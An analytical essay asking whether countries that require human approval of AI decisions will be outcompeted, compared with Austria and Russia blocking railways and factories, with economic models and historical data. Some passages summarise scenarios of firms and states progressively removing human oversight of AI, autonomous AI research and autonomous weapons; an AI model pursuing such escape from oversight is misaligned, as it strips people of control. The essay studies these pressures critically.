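# Will countries that restrict AI autonomy be outcompeted, as states that blocked industry were?

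## What exactly is being claimed?

In the first half of the nineteenth century, the rulers of Austria and Russia held back railways and factories, partly because they feared an industrial society would be harder to rule. Both countries fell behind Britain and the states that copied it. Several writers on artificial intelligence expect something similar to happen to countries that refuse to let AI systems make decisions on their own. The comparison is hard to assess because "refuse" and "fall behind" can each mean several things.

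### Autonomy and use

AI autonomy is the extent to which an AI system decides and acts without a person approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks it on five levels, according to the role left to the user, and treats it as a design decision separate from what the system is able to do. To illustrate this, the paper follows one request, for an analysis of generative AI's effect on the American economy since ChatGPT's release, through all five levels while holding the model's capability constant. But the two are not fully independent. Morris and colleagues, whose older scale appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, expect higher levels of autonomy to arrive as systems become more generally capable. That is plausible, since few people would let a weak system run unattended, though the owner of a strong system can still require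 approval for each step.

Delegation means handing a decision or task to an AI system that may complete it without human approval. People have always done something similar with one another. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes societies as relying on members who hand control of a task, or its execution, to someone more skilled. A country is restrictive if its law or policy keeps people involved in decisions that AI could make alone, and permissive if it does not require this. Restrictive countries typically use human approval rules, which legally require a person to review or authorise what an AI system decides. Some governments already impose such rules for some decisions.

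None of this limits how much AI a country uses. A restrictive country could run AI in every ministry and factory and still require a person to approve what the systems do.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose AI has spent a year writing targeted advertisements from detailed human briefs. The company then finds it cheaper to ask for a new campaign based on past successes, and may in time give the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. The company relies on AI throughout, but it delegates only once the system can act without anyone checking. Similarly, a benefits office can have an AI system read a disability claim and draft a decision for an official to sign, or it can let the system issue the decision and start the payments.

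*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes research that AI assists from research that AI systems carry out with full autonomy, designing their own successors. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). In the same report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI's improvement of itself may need limits. So a laboratory can use AI to write nearly all its code and still leave open how much of the work should run without people. The distinction is clearer in weapons, where a drone can pick out a possible target and wait for an operator to authorise the shot, or select a target and fire by itself.

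A country can also restrict AI autonomy in one field and allow it in another. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, separated the question of whether machines should govern people from whether people should let machines do more of their work and decision-making independently. A government could reject machine rule outright and still allow AI autonomy in nearly everything else.

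### What a country can lose

A country is outcompeted when it loses something because rivals did what it refused to do. The mildest loss is in relative income, where the country grows, perhaps quickly, but others grow faster. A country can also lose influence in alliances, trade talks and the setting of technical standards. It can lose the freedom to keep its own policy if foreign pressure or cost leaves the government no tolerable way to maintain its restrictions. Finally, it can lose statehood through conquest or absorption.

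Forecasts that restrictive countries will lose out seldom specify what they will lose. A country can fall several places in income rankings and still keep its laws, its borders and a fair amount of influence abroad. Different losses also require very different evidence. A small productivity gap would be enough to show that a country had lost income, but not that it would be conquered.

Such losses change the world's mix of policies by two routes. Selection is change that comes about because units with one trait shrink or vanish while others grow. Imitation under threat is change that comes about because a government copies its rivals for fear of falling behind. Evolutionary theory has a compact way of keeping the two apart, the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that Darwinian reasoning does not depend on genes. Let *z* be the share of a country's decisions that it delegates and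 *w* the factor by which its economy grows over some period, and weight each country by the initial size of its economy. The average amount of delegation then changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The covariance term measures selection, and it is positive when countries that delegate more also grow more. The other term measures changes that countries make to their own policies, including by imitation. Suppose two economies start at equal size, one delegating everything it can (*z* = 1) and the other nothing (*z* = 0), and over a generation the first doubles while the second grows by half. Selection alone raises the share of their combined output produced under delegation from 50 to 57 per cent. If the restrictive government becomes frightened and copies its rival, that share rises to 100 per cent. The numbers are invented,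 but growth rates rarely differ by much more than this for long, and countries seldom cease to exist. Anyone who forecasts that restriction will vanish quickly is therefore mostly predicting that frightened governments will abandon it.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the case that restrictive countries cannot last runs as follows.

1. Delegation gives a real advantage: a country that lets AI systems act without approval gains wealth, knowledge or military strength over one that uses the same systems with approval.
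2. A restrictive country cannot get that advantage another way.
3. Some rivals will delegate.
4. Rivals or markets punish falling behind severely enough to end the policy or the state.

If all four hold, a restrictive country eventually gives up its restrictions or ceases to exist. The conclusion does not follow if any of them fails, although the restrictions may still leave the country worse off.

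Premise 1 compares AI that needs approval with AI that doesn't. Evidence that firms with AI outperform firms without it is irrelevant to this premise, though much of the writing on the subject confuses the two comparisons.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, disputes premise 2. Aguirre worries about systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and proposes "Tool AI" instead, meaning powerful systems that stay under meaningful human control. Aguirre thinks such tools can deliver the medical and scientific benefits that people hope to get from more autonomous systems. Both this claim and its denial are predictions about engineering. Aguirre also wants hard caps on the computing power that goes into AI, a much heavier restriction than a human approval rule, but a country could accept the claim about tools without the caps. A restrictive country might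 also find other substitutes for autonomous AI, such as hiring more reviewers or buying medicines that a permissive country's AI discovered.

Premise 3 would fail if the main rivals agreed to hold back together. Hendrycks grants that global coordination could thwart selection, though he says it would have to be unprecedented. Writing with Schmidt and Wang two years later, he is harsher about voluntary pauses in AI development. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. A pact to keep people involved in particular decisions would be less restrictive than a pause, but it might be even harder to verify, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just clicked "approve".

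Governments may imitate a rival under threat even if premise 3 is false, as long as they believe it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises this worry about warfare, where the thought that the other side might be delegating to AI can sound compelling even if the sellers of military AI have exaggerated the threat. If every government delegates because it suspects the others are doing so, the suspicion becomes correct. Amodei gave a more guarded version of this reasoning in February 2026 when, as Mills recounts, he argued that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first.

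Premise 4 is needed to conclude that restrictions are bound to fail, and not only that they reduce income. Lost income does not by itself end a policy, because voters and rulers can decide that the policy is worth it.

### Who makes the case

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, writes mostly about selection among AI systems. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet them easily, since developers build many kinds, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever sells. In his account, the firms and governments that use AI do the selecting. They check the output carefully at first, but checking costs money, so they drop the checks as months pass without a correction. Hendrycks writes that companies and countries that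 resist "will simply be outcompeted".

That line comes from a scenario he labels hypothetical, and it is explicitly conditional on the systems being highly skilled at the work. His three conditions also fit states far less well than software. There are only about two hundred countries, few disappear in any decade, and a country's future conduct need not resemble its past, because a parliament can reverse a policy quickly. The argument about countries therefore has to rest mostly on imitation. Selection is a stronger force among firms, which fail often, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect it to work against companies that keep strict human oversight.

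*Superintelligence Strategy* repeats the forecast that those who refuse to rely on AI to guide decisions will fall behind, and that an army without AI would be no match for one that has it. Both statements are about using AI. The case for autonomy depends on a further claim, that commerce will move too fast for people to follow, so replacing human managers with AI decision-makers starts to look inevitable. That may be true in only some trades. The same document lists meaningful human control over AI-assisted military command among the hard problems of building a strong army, so Hendrycks and colleagues evidently think such control is worth trying to keep. None of them presents this shift to AI decision-making as good news. Mills reports that Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

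Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later moved to Google DeepMind, worked out the more general theory in the 2010s and called it military–economic adaptationism. It holds that economic and military competition confine societies to a narrow set of paths, whatever their members would prefer. He restated it in a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Critics of technological determinism argue that a technology only makes new choices possible. Dafoe accepts this but adds that competition forces people to take up those choices. Many groups can ignore a new technology, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

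Dafoe pictures the pressure in layers. What two people build in a workshop depends on their own ideas, but if they want it to spread, they need money and so face economic competition. Above that is military competition, which over most of history eventually reached every society. Wars are rare, so most of the pressure works through anticipation. Dafoe compares this to aircraft design, where engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one plane after another. Governments likewise anticipate defeat and reform before it happens, which is a form of imitation under threat. He concedes that a critic could instead attribute the same reform to ideology, such as a belief in capitalism or in military greatness, and that historians may have trouble telling which explanation is right.

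The theory applies at large scales and over long periods. Dafoe compares this to the sea, where wind explains the ripples but the Moon explains changes in water level around the world. At smaller scales, people do make choices. Dafoe's main historical case is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers gave up firearms and kept the outside world at a distance for roughly two hundred years, until American steamships arrived in 1853. He stresses that the choice had a time limit, but with a limit that long, a country could keep a human approval rule for fifty years without contradicting the theory. This makes the theory hard to refute and of limited use to a legislator. AI might shorten the limit, since Hendrycks and colleagues think that fully autonomous research could compress a decade of AI progress into a year.

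The penalty also varies. In a case Dafoe takes from the historian Thomas Hughes, Britain long preferred local power stations, which suited its taste for local control. It moved to a national grid when the costs grew excessive and war added to the pressure, but it lost nothing beyond that policy. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, though he thinks the fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences domestic politics.

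History can test premise 4, because states have fallen behind before and the record shows what happened to them. It also provides some evidence on premise 3, because it shows how often rivals agreed or otherwise managed to hold back from a useful technology together. Premises 1 and 2 are about what AI systems achieve with and without a person approving their decisions, so only evidence about AI can test them.

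## Why would rulers block a technology that makes their country richer?

Holding back industry was a strange choice for the rulers of Austria and Russia, because a growing economy gives a ruler more to tax. An absolute monarch could have allowed the railways, taxed their owners and spent the money on regiments. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) asked more broadly why poor countries don't simply copy what rich ones have done, when it awarded the economics prize to Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson for their work on political institutions.

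Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers may block a useful innovation because, although it enlarges the economy, it can also make them easier to remove, and a ruler who has lost office collects no taxes. They call this the political replacement effect, after the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that an established monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because part of what it earns from the innovation replaces profits it already had.

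Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) turned the idea into a small mathematical model in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, first circulated as a working paper in 2002. The model's main result is that very insecure and very secure rulers both welcome new technology, while rulers in between block it.

### How the model works

The model has a ruler, citizens and an unlimited number of possible successors to the ruler. Output depends only on the country's technology, which Acemoglu and Robinson define broadly to include laws and institutions, so a new court system also counts as an innovation. Events happen in the same order in every period.

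1. The ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology. Adoption is free and multiplies output by α, a number greater than 1.
2. Everyone learns what it would cost to remove the ruler this time.
3. The citizens keep the ruler or bring in a new one.
4. A new ruler, if there is one, decides whether to adopt the technology.
5. Whoever is now in power taxes the citizens at the highest rate they will bear before they move into untaxed work.

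Removing a ruler costs the country a share of its output, and the size of that share depends heavily on luck. If the ruler has adopted the technology, the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between μ − ½ and μ + ½, where μ is the ruler's advantage of incumbency. When μ is zero, a change of ruler is as likely to help the economy as to harm it. When μ is higher, a change usually costs more. The cost can be negative, since some rulers are so incompetent that the country gains by removing them.

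If the ruler has blocked the technology, the cost lies between γμ − ½ and γμ + ½ instead, where γ is at least 1. So γ measures how far innovation erodes the ruler's advantage. At γ = 2, adopting the technology halves the average cost of getting rid of the ruler.

Citizens care only about their income. They know that any new ruler will adopt the technology, because it provides more to tax and a new ruler faces no further challenge that period. If the current ruler has adopted it, citizens already have the benefit, so they replace the ruler only if the cost of doing so is negative. If the current ruler has blocked it, replacement also brings the new technology, so citizens will accept any cost below α − 1, the proportional gain in output. The ruler therefore keeps office with probability ½ + μ after adopting and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after blocking.

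Income from office is proportional to output, and a ruler who loses office gets nothing from then on. The ruler multiplies the size of the economy by the chance of still being in charge of it, and adopts if

$$\alpha\left[\tfrac12+\mu\right]\;\ge\;\left[\tfrac12+\gamma\mu-(\alpha-1)\right]$$

Each expression in square brackets is a probability, so a value below 0 counts as 0 and a value above 1 counts as 1. The ruler's patience does not appear in the condition because it affects both sides equally.

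### Three kinds of ruler

Suppose, for illustration, that an innovation raises output by 15 per cent (α = 1.15) and halves the average cost of removing the ruler (γ = 2).

| Advantage of incumbency (μ) | Chance of keeping office after adopting | Chance after blocking | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.575 | 0.35 | adopts |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.805 | 0.75 | adopts |
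| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | blocks |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.035 | 1.00 | adopts |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 | adopts |

At μ = 0 the ruler has no protection against being replaced, and citizens will usually remove anyone who denies them the technology, so adopting is both safer and more profitable. At μ = 0.5 the ruler stays in office either way, and adopts for the extra revenue. At μ = 0.3 blocking raises the chance of staying in office from 80 to 95 per cent, and the 15 per cent larger economy that comes with adopting does not make up for the added risk. With these values of α and γ, rulers block when μ lies between about 0.265 and 0.37.

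Adopting also increases the risk to the ruler at μ = 0.2, but the added risk is small and the revenue is worth it. Rulers therefore block a technology only when their fear of losing power outweighs the gain, which is why Acemoglu and Robinson find blocking more likely for innovations that raise output only a little.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, secure rulers adopt the technology only because their chance of survival cannot exceed 100 percent. Without that cap, a larger incumbency advantage would only make blocking more attractive. Acemoglu and Robinson also give a simpler rule, that rulers block whenever γ exceeds α + 3(α − 1)/2μ, but it ignores the cap. It wrongly predicts blocking at μ = 0.4, so it is reliable only for less secure rulers.

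Blocking harms the country far more than it benefits the ruler. If the ruler at μ = 0.3 adopted the technology, output would grow by an average of 17 per cent a period, counting the benefit of occasionally removing a bad ruler. If the ruler blocks, average growth is about an eighth of 1 per cent, because the technology arrives only when citizens overthrow a ruler, which happens in one period out of twenty, and the upheaval cancels most of the benefit. The new ruler adopts on taking power but faces the same calculation in the next period and starts blocking too, so in this version of the model the country never permanently escapes blocking.

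Acemoglu and Robinson place real countries along the same scale. They put the nineteenth-century United States at the low end, since its politicians had to compete hard for votes and could not easily entrench themselves. They put Britain and Germany after the 1850s at the high end. In Britain, the House of Lords protected landowners into the twentieth century. Russia and Austria fall in between, with monarchs who were strong enough to block railways but not sure they would keep power if railways were built. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, a country can industrialize under at least two kinds of rulers, those who have to compete for office and those who feel safe in it.

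### Why innovation would weaken a ruler

In the model, whether a ruler blocks innovation depends on γ, which measures how much innovation erodes the ruler's position. Without that erosion, no ruler would block innovation, because citizens are more inclined to keep a ruler who makes them richer. At μ = 0.3 and α = 1.15, rulers block only when γ exceeds 1.9, which is a lot of erosion. Acemoglu and Robinson give three reasons to expect it.

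One reason is that new technology often enriches people outside the ruling group, who can then use their money to take power. Factory owners took power from landed aristocrats this way across much of Europe.

Another reason is that new technology can make it harder for a ruler to know where to station troops. Suppose a country has ten provinces and the ruler knows which two are restless. The ruler can put half the army in each of the two. If a railway or a new industry changes who wins and who loses, any two of the ten might revolt, so each province gets a tenth of the army. Suppose a revolt has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in a province with half the army, and a 20 per cent chance in one with a tenth. The risk of overthrow then rises from about 10 per cent to 36 per cent, even though the number of restless provinces is still two. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explanation fits rulers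 who worried mainly about revolution by workers in new industrial towns.

Finally, rulers hold power because their talents suit existing conditions. Someone who has beaten every challenger in an agrarian country is probably good at governing one, but may be no better than anyone else at governing it once it industrializes.

The model itself does not choose among the three. It simply represents them all by a lower cost of removal.

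### Rents and schooling

Rulers often have income that does not grow with technology, such as feudal dues or revenue from a mine. Economists call this a rent. When Acemoglu and Robinson add a fixed rent to the model, blocking becomes more likely, because a ruler who loses office also loses the rent, and the innovation does not increase it. For example, the ruler at μ = 0.2 adopts in the table above. If this ruler values next period's income at 90 per cent of this period's, they will block instead once the fixed rent is worth more than about one and a half times the tax revenue.

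Human capital, meaning the skills of the workforce, makes a ruler less likely to block new technology. Skilled workers produce more with new machinery, which raises the tax revenue from adopting it. If their skills double that revenue, the rent must also double before the ruler blocks. Acemoglu and Robinson treat skills as given, but note that a nervous ruler might refuse to build schools for the same reason as railways, because educated people find it easier to organise.

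Adding rents also means that blocking eventually ends in some countries. The occasional overthrow still brings in a little technology, so output rises slowly while the rent stays fixed, until taxes matter more to the ruler than the rent does. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that this may take a very long time. It never happens with the ruler at μ = 0.3, who would block even with no rent.

### Adding a foreign threat

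Acemoglu and Robinson next add the threat of foreign invasion to the threat from opponents at home. A ruler who suffers a successful invasion loses everything. The danger depends on δ, the foreign state's technology relative to the home country's before the ruler decides, and φ, how threatening that state is for other reasons. The ruler escapes invasion with probability α/(φδ) after adopting the new technology and 1/(φδ) after blocking it, or with certainty if the fraction exceeds 1.

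If φδ = 1.5, the ruler who blocked at μ = 0.3 has a 77 per cent chance of escaping invasion after adopting and a 67 per cent chance after blocking. Multiplying the earlier values by these chances gives 0.705 for adopting and 0.633 for blocking, so the ruler now adopts. This is the simplest form of imitation under threat, since nothing has changed at home and the ruler fears domestic opponents as much as before.

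Blocking is still slightly safer, however. Counting both dangers, this ruler has a 61 per cent chance of surviving after adopting and a 63 per cent chance after blocking. The foreign threat has cut the safety advantage of blocking from 15 percentage points to 2, and the extra revenue from adopting outweighs what remains. Even a much weaker threat would lead the ruler to adopt. The ruler switches once φδ passes about 1.03, which means a chance of conquest of roughly 3 per cent after blocking and none after adopting.

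Some rulers would block a new technology however severe the foreign threat. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that a more severe threat typically makes blocking less likely, but in their formula the effect stops growing once φδ exceeds α. Beyond that point, adopting improves the odds of escaping the threat by the same proportion, however strong the enemy is. A ruler with μ = 0.2 and γ = 3, for whom innovation is very dangerous at home, blocks whether the neighbour is weak or overwhelmingly strong. A foreign threat sways rulers who were already close to adopting, but it may not sway those who most fear the effects of innovation at home.

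The model's assumptions about timing are also optimistic. The ruler learns of the danger one period ahead, and the new technology strengthens the country's defences immediately. A real government that starts building railways when it sees the enemy coming will probably finish them too late. Acemoglu and Robinson had in mind cases such as Russia, where the court turned to railways after losing the Crimean War.

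### Protecting income or protecting power

Earlier economists mostly assumed that people block new technology to protect their incomes. Mancur Olson developed the idea at length in 1982, and Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, set out how such people get their way. Almost any new technique makes someone worse off, so a society needs some rule for deciding between conflicting wishes. In a market, what people buy determines the outcome, and in a referendum everyone has one vote. A parliament, a court or a violent mob can also decide. People who expect to lose under one rule try to move the decision to another, so a craftsman who can't compete with a machine may ask the government to ban it. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, adds that few economies have ever left such decisions to the market alone.

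*Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) showed how voters could block new technology even without a ruler who fears losing power. In the model, people live for three periods. Someone who spends two periods working with one technology becomes a manager of it in the third and earns more. Managers need young workers under them, and a new technology draws young workers away. People who have invested in an old technology therefore vote for a prohibitive tax on new ones, even though the tax raises no revenue. The young vote against it. In the example economies computed in the paper, the initial mix of skills determines whether the country grows indefinitely or stagnates.

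They give a smaller real-world example, in which printing workers trained in the old methods delayed computerised typesetting. The later *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996) describes a less bleak outcome, a long cycle in which earlier innovators block newer technology until they leave the economy.

The losses from blocking technology may be large. Prescott and Parente (1997), in *Monopoly Rights*, modelled industries in which a coalition of workers or other suppliers has the sole right to serve firms that use the existing process. They calculated that ending this arrangement could roughly triple output with no extra inputs, whereas earlier studies had put the cost of monopoly at a few per cent of output at most. Their figure comes from a model, but some real industries resemble it. Postrel, in *The wealth of nations depends on how open they are*, retells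 Prescott and Parente's account of Indian textile mills in the early twentieth century, where strikes kept owners from giving each worker more looms and steep tariffs shut out foreign cloth that might have forced the mills to change. Desmet and Parente found that suppliers have less reason to resist new technology in larger markets, which also suggests that tariffs help resistance last.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, argue that this literature blames the wrong groups. They think innovations are blocked by "political losers", people who have power and expect the innovation to take it from them. A group powerful enough to ban a machine should also be powerful enough to tax it, and would gain more from the tax. People who lose income but have no power can't block anything. The famous example is the Luddites, English weavers put out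 of work by mechanisation, who failed to stop it. People who will keep their power have no need to block an innovation.

They support this with a simpler model, in which a monopolist controls the government and a rival has a better way to make the same product. The monopolist can pay to keep the rival out, or let the rival in and tax the sales. A monopolist who is certain to stay in power chooses the tax if the new method is good enough.

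Whether taxing a rival beats keeping it out depends on how much more productive the rival's method is. In their formula, if a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 2 per cent, the method has to be more than twice as productive before taxing is the better choice. If the same price cut raises sales by 5 per cent, an improvement of just over a quarter is enough. So even a perfectly secure monopolist would ban a modest improvement, purely for money, if the ban cost little. The reply to the interest-group theorists is therefore persuasive for a large improvement such as steam power, but much less so for a slightly better loom.

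The historical evidence for the reply is also mixed. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that British landowners stood to lose from industry but did not resist it because they expected to keep their political power. But they also note that British land rents rose during the first half of the nineteenth century and fell only from the 1870s. The landowners were not yet losing money when resistance would have mattered, so their tolerance tells us little about how a group behaves when it loses income but expects to keep power. Prussia is a better case. Its landed nobles, the Junkers, allied with the industrialists, kept their influence and used it after the 1870s to get trade protection for their crops, as we would expect of a group that can make others share the gains.

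Acemoglu and Robinson call their theory fundamentally different from the older one, but in both, the losers resist new technology because they don't trust the winners to compensate them later. Krusell and Rios-Rull admit that their voters might accept new technology if the winners could compensate them. They leave such payments out partly because governments can't reliably commit to making them. Acemoglu and Robinson likewise argue that nobody can credibly promise to compensate rulers who have given up power. The theories differ on which losers are strong enough to block the technology. In a handbook chapter on institutions and growth, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) list both economic losers and political losers as sources of inefficiency.

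### What the model cannot show

A model like this can show that blocking may be rational for a ruler, but not that any particular ruler blocked for this reason. Acemoglu and Robinson rely on historians for that, and describe their readings of individual countries as "necessarily speculative". They did not measure μ or γ for any country, and call for research to develop measures of political competition and of elites' attitudes to technology.

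Without such measures, the theory can fit almost any history after the fact. The Junkers opposed factories in eastern Prussia in the first half of the nineteenth century and tolerated industry in the second half, so Acemoglu and Robinson infer that the Junkers had become more secure. They explain the change in Russian policy after the Crimean War by the foreign threat, but they also suggest that the defeat weakened the monarchy at home. In their model, that can also move a ruler from blocking to adopting. Both explanations may be true, but we can't tell from the model how much each contributed.

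The model's prediction of blocking also depends heavily on the assumption that a fallen ruler gets nothing. If the ruler at μ = 0.3 could count on a retirement worth a fifth as much as office, adopting would be just as attractive as blocking. A prime minister who loses an election keeps a house, a pension and a chance of returning, whereas a deposed emperor might lose his life. The model treats elections and revolts alike, and Acemoglu and Robinson say that a better one would have to distinguish them. As it stands, the model is a more convincing account of absolute monarchs than of elected governments.

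The model also doesn't cover restrictions that the public wants. In it, all citizens gain from every innovation and would adopt it, so only a ruler can block one. Krusell and Rios-Rull are a better guide to bans that voters support.

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the innovation is good for the country and that everyone knows it, so blocking it is by definition a mistake for the country. Mokyr doubts that blocking is always a mistake. American aircraft makers changed their designs so rapidly after the First World War that he thinks they probably delayed a standard, mass-produced plane that would have made flying cheaper. Somewhat more resistance to new designs might have served the industry better.

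## What did blocking industry cost?

Austria and Russia are the obvious cases for studying the effects of blocking industry, because their officials gave reasons for refusing factories and railways, and neighbouring governments made different choices in the same decades. But most of the economic gap between them and Germany opened after they had stopped blocking industry, so working out how much of it the blocking caused takes some care.

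### Austria

Francis I came to the throne in 1792, and the following year French revolutionaries executed his aunt, Marie Antoinette. Acemoglu and Robinson, drawing on the historian Herman Freudenberger, write that the revolution convinced his senior officials that factories would create an industrial working class that would spread revolutionary ideas. The officials therefore opposed large enterprises and tried to keep people on the land. In 1802 the government banned new factories in Vienna. Austrian nobles also worried that modernisation would dissolve the ties holding their multi-ethnic empire together.

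After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Francis and Prince Metternich, his foreign minister and later chancellor, set out to prevent another French Revolution anywhere in Europe. Every proposal for change needed the emperor's consent, which he gave reluctantly. He rejected a design for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country".

Francis died in 1835, and Austria's first steam railway opened two years later. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Metternich's government otherwise kept Francis's policies until the revolution of 1848, which drove Metternich into exile. The governments that followed freed the peasants from their duties to landlords and then promoted industry vigorously. The historian Eduard März dates the start of Austria's industrial age to the 1850s.

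The policy had failed to prevent revolution, and more railways probably would not have made the revolution worse. The German states had far more track than Austria in 1848, but their revolutions were about as intense.

### Russia

Nicholas I became tsar in December 1825, during an attempted coup by army officers, the Decembrists. His finance minister until 1844, Count Kankrin, rejected railway proposals because railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age". The economic historian Paul Gregory writes that the government feared that industry would gather revolutionary workers in the cities, that railways would let them move about, and that education would turn people against the monarchy. In 1849, just after revolutions across much of Europe, the government barred new spinning mills and iron foundries from Moscow.

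Serfdom held back industry less deliberately. Serfs were bound to an estate and owed its owner labour or dues, so they could not freely leave for a factory town. Serfdom also gave landowners a rent that made blocking industry more attractive to them, and since land is easy to confiscate, they stood to lose nearly everything in a revolution.

Policy changed after Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856. The new tsar, Alexander II, began building railways on a large scale, introduced Western-style courts and freed the serfs in 1861. Industry grew rapidly, but a wave of strikes followed in 1902 and 1903, and then a revolution in 1905. Acemoglu and Robinson think this confirmed the old fears about industry. Perhaps it did, but the revolution came nearly fifty years after the policy changed, when Russia was also losing a war with Japan. The events of 1848 are better evidence for Nicholas I's caution,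 because revolution spread across much of the Continent that year but did not reach Russia.

### How far they fell behind

In 1850 Britain had almost 10,000 kilometres of railway and the German states almost 6,000. The Habsburg lands had about 1,600. Russia, with by far the largest population of the four, had about 500.

Paul Bairoch estimated these countries' industrial output per head, and Angus Maddison estimated their income per head. On both scales, Britain in 1900 equals 100.

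| | Industry, 1800 | Industry, 1860 | Industry, 1913 | Income, 1820 | Income, 1870 | Income, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 | 38 | 71 | 110 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 | 25 | 43 | 86 |
| Austria-Hungary (income: Austria only) | 7 | 11 | 32 | 28 | 41 | 76 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 | 16 | 23 | 33 |

Maddison's Austrian figures leave out Hungary and the other poorer parts of the empire, so they make it look considerably richer than it was.

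Between 1800 and 1860, Austria-Hungary's industrial output per head fell from 44 to 17 per cent of Britain's, and Russia's fell from 38 to 13 per cent. But Germany's also fell, from 50 to 23 per cent. Britain was pulling ahead of the whole Continent, including countries whose rulers did not oppose factories.

More surprisingly, Austria-Hungary fell much further behind Germany after it stopped blocking industry. In 1860, shortly after the blocking ended, its industrial output per head was still nearly three-quarters of Germany's. By 1913 it was less than two-fifths, although its governments had been promoting industry for about sixty years. Between 1860 and 1913, Russia fell from about half of Germany's level to less than a quarter.

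One explanation is that blocking industry does most of its damage late. A country that reaches 1860 with few engineers, few mechanised firms and little railway track is badly placed for the steel, chemical and electrical industries that come next. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, argues that periods of disruption can amplify the effects of quite small differences between countries, and he counts the spread of industrial technology and today's decisions about AI among such periods. Alternatively, Germany may have had advantages of its own, such as the Ruhr's coal, that would have let it pull away whatever Francis I had decided about railways.

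The income figures are less dramatic. Austrian income per head fell from 74 per cent of Britain's in 1820 to 58 per cent in 1870, then recovered to 69 per cent by 1913. A country with a level gap stays poorer by a constant proportion, while one with a growth gap keeps falling further behind. Austria had a growth gap with Britain between 1820 and 1870, a period that included the blocking years. Russian income per head fell from 42 to 32 per cent of Britain's by 1870 and was still at 30 per cent in 1913, so its gap after 1870 was close to a pure level gap.

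### What historians dispute

The role of state opposition in slow Habsburg growth is less settled than Acemoglu and Robinson suggest when they describe it as the consensus explanation. David Good and John Komlos, two economic historians of the empire, have argued that its economy grew gradually, with no long stagnation before 1848 and no sudden acceleration afterward.

Maddison's figures fit their view fairly well. Austrian income per head grew by about 0.8 per cent a year between 1820 and 1870. French income grew at about the same rate, although no emperor turned railways away there, and Italian and Spanish income grew more slowly. However, estimates of income in 1820 are rough, and the Austrian figures cover only the most prosperous part of the empire.

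Neither government refused railways altogether. During Francis's reign a company built a horse-drawn line between Linz and Budweis, one of the first railways on the Continent. In 1841, with Metternich still in office, the Austrian state undertook to build main lines itself. Under Nicholas I, Russia opened a short line from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo in 1837 and a much longer one to Moscow in 1851, though Acemoglu and Robinson write that it built only one. The tsar had overruled Kankrin and other ministers to get the Moscow line. So the two governments' resistance delayed railways by a few years in Austria and by roughly two decades in Russia.

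Geography and poverty also account for some of the gap. In 1820, before any country had a public steam railway, Russian income per head was already about two-fifths of Britain's. The richest coalfield Russia could then reach, the Donets basin, was far from both Moscow and St Petersburg. But a huge country whose rivers freeze for months has more to gain from railways than a small one with good canals, so delaying them probably hurt Russia more than it would have hurt Belgium.

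Germany is also an imperfect comparison for Austria. Prussian officials were suspicious of railways at first and encouraged little industry beyond what the army could use. Both governments therefore resisted industry, but Prussia's stopped resisting sooner. Austria might have looked worse next to a German state that had welcomed industry from the beginning.

### The Ottoman press and the Woosung railway

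The Ottoman bans on printing in 1485 and 1515, which writers on blocked technology often mention, may never have happened. The historian Kathryn Schwartz argues that the story rests on European writers' accounts, not on any surviving Ottoman decree. Jewish printers were working in Constantinople by the 1490s, so there was at least no general ban.

In a better-documented Ottoman case, Sultan Selim III tried to modernise the army, the tax system and the economy in 1792 and 1793. As Acemoglu and Robinson recount, the religious judges, the big landholders and the janissaries (an old military corps) saw the reforms as a threat and joined forces to depose him in 1807. Even a ruler who wants reform may therefore hold back because powerful people would punish it.

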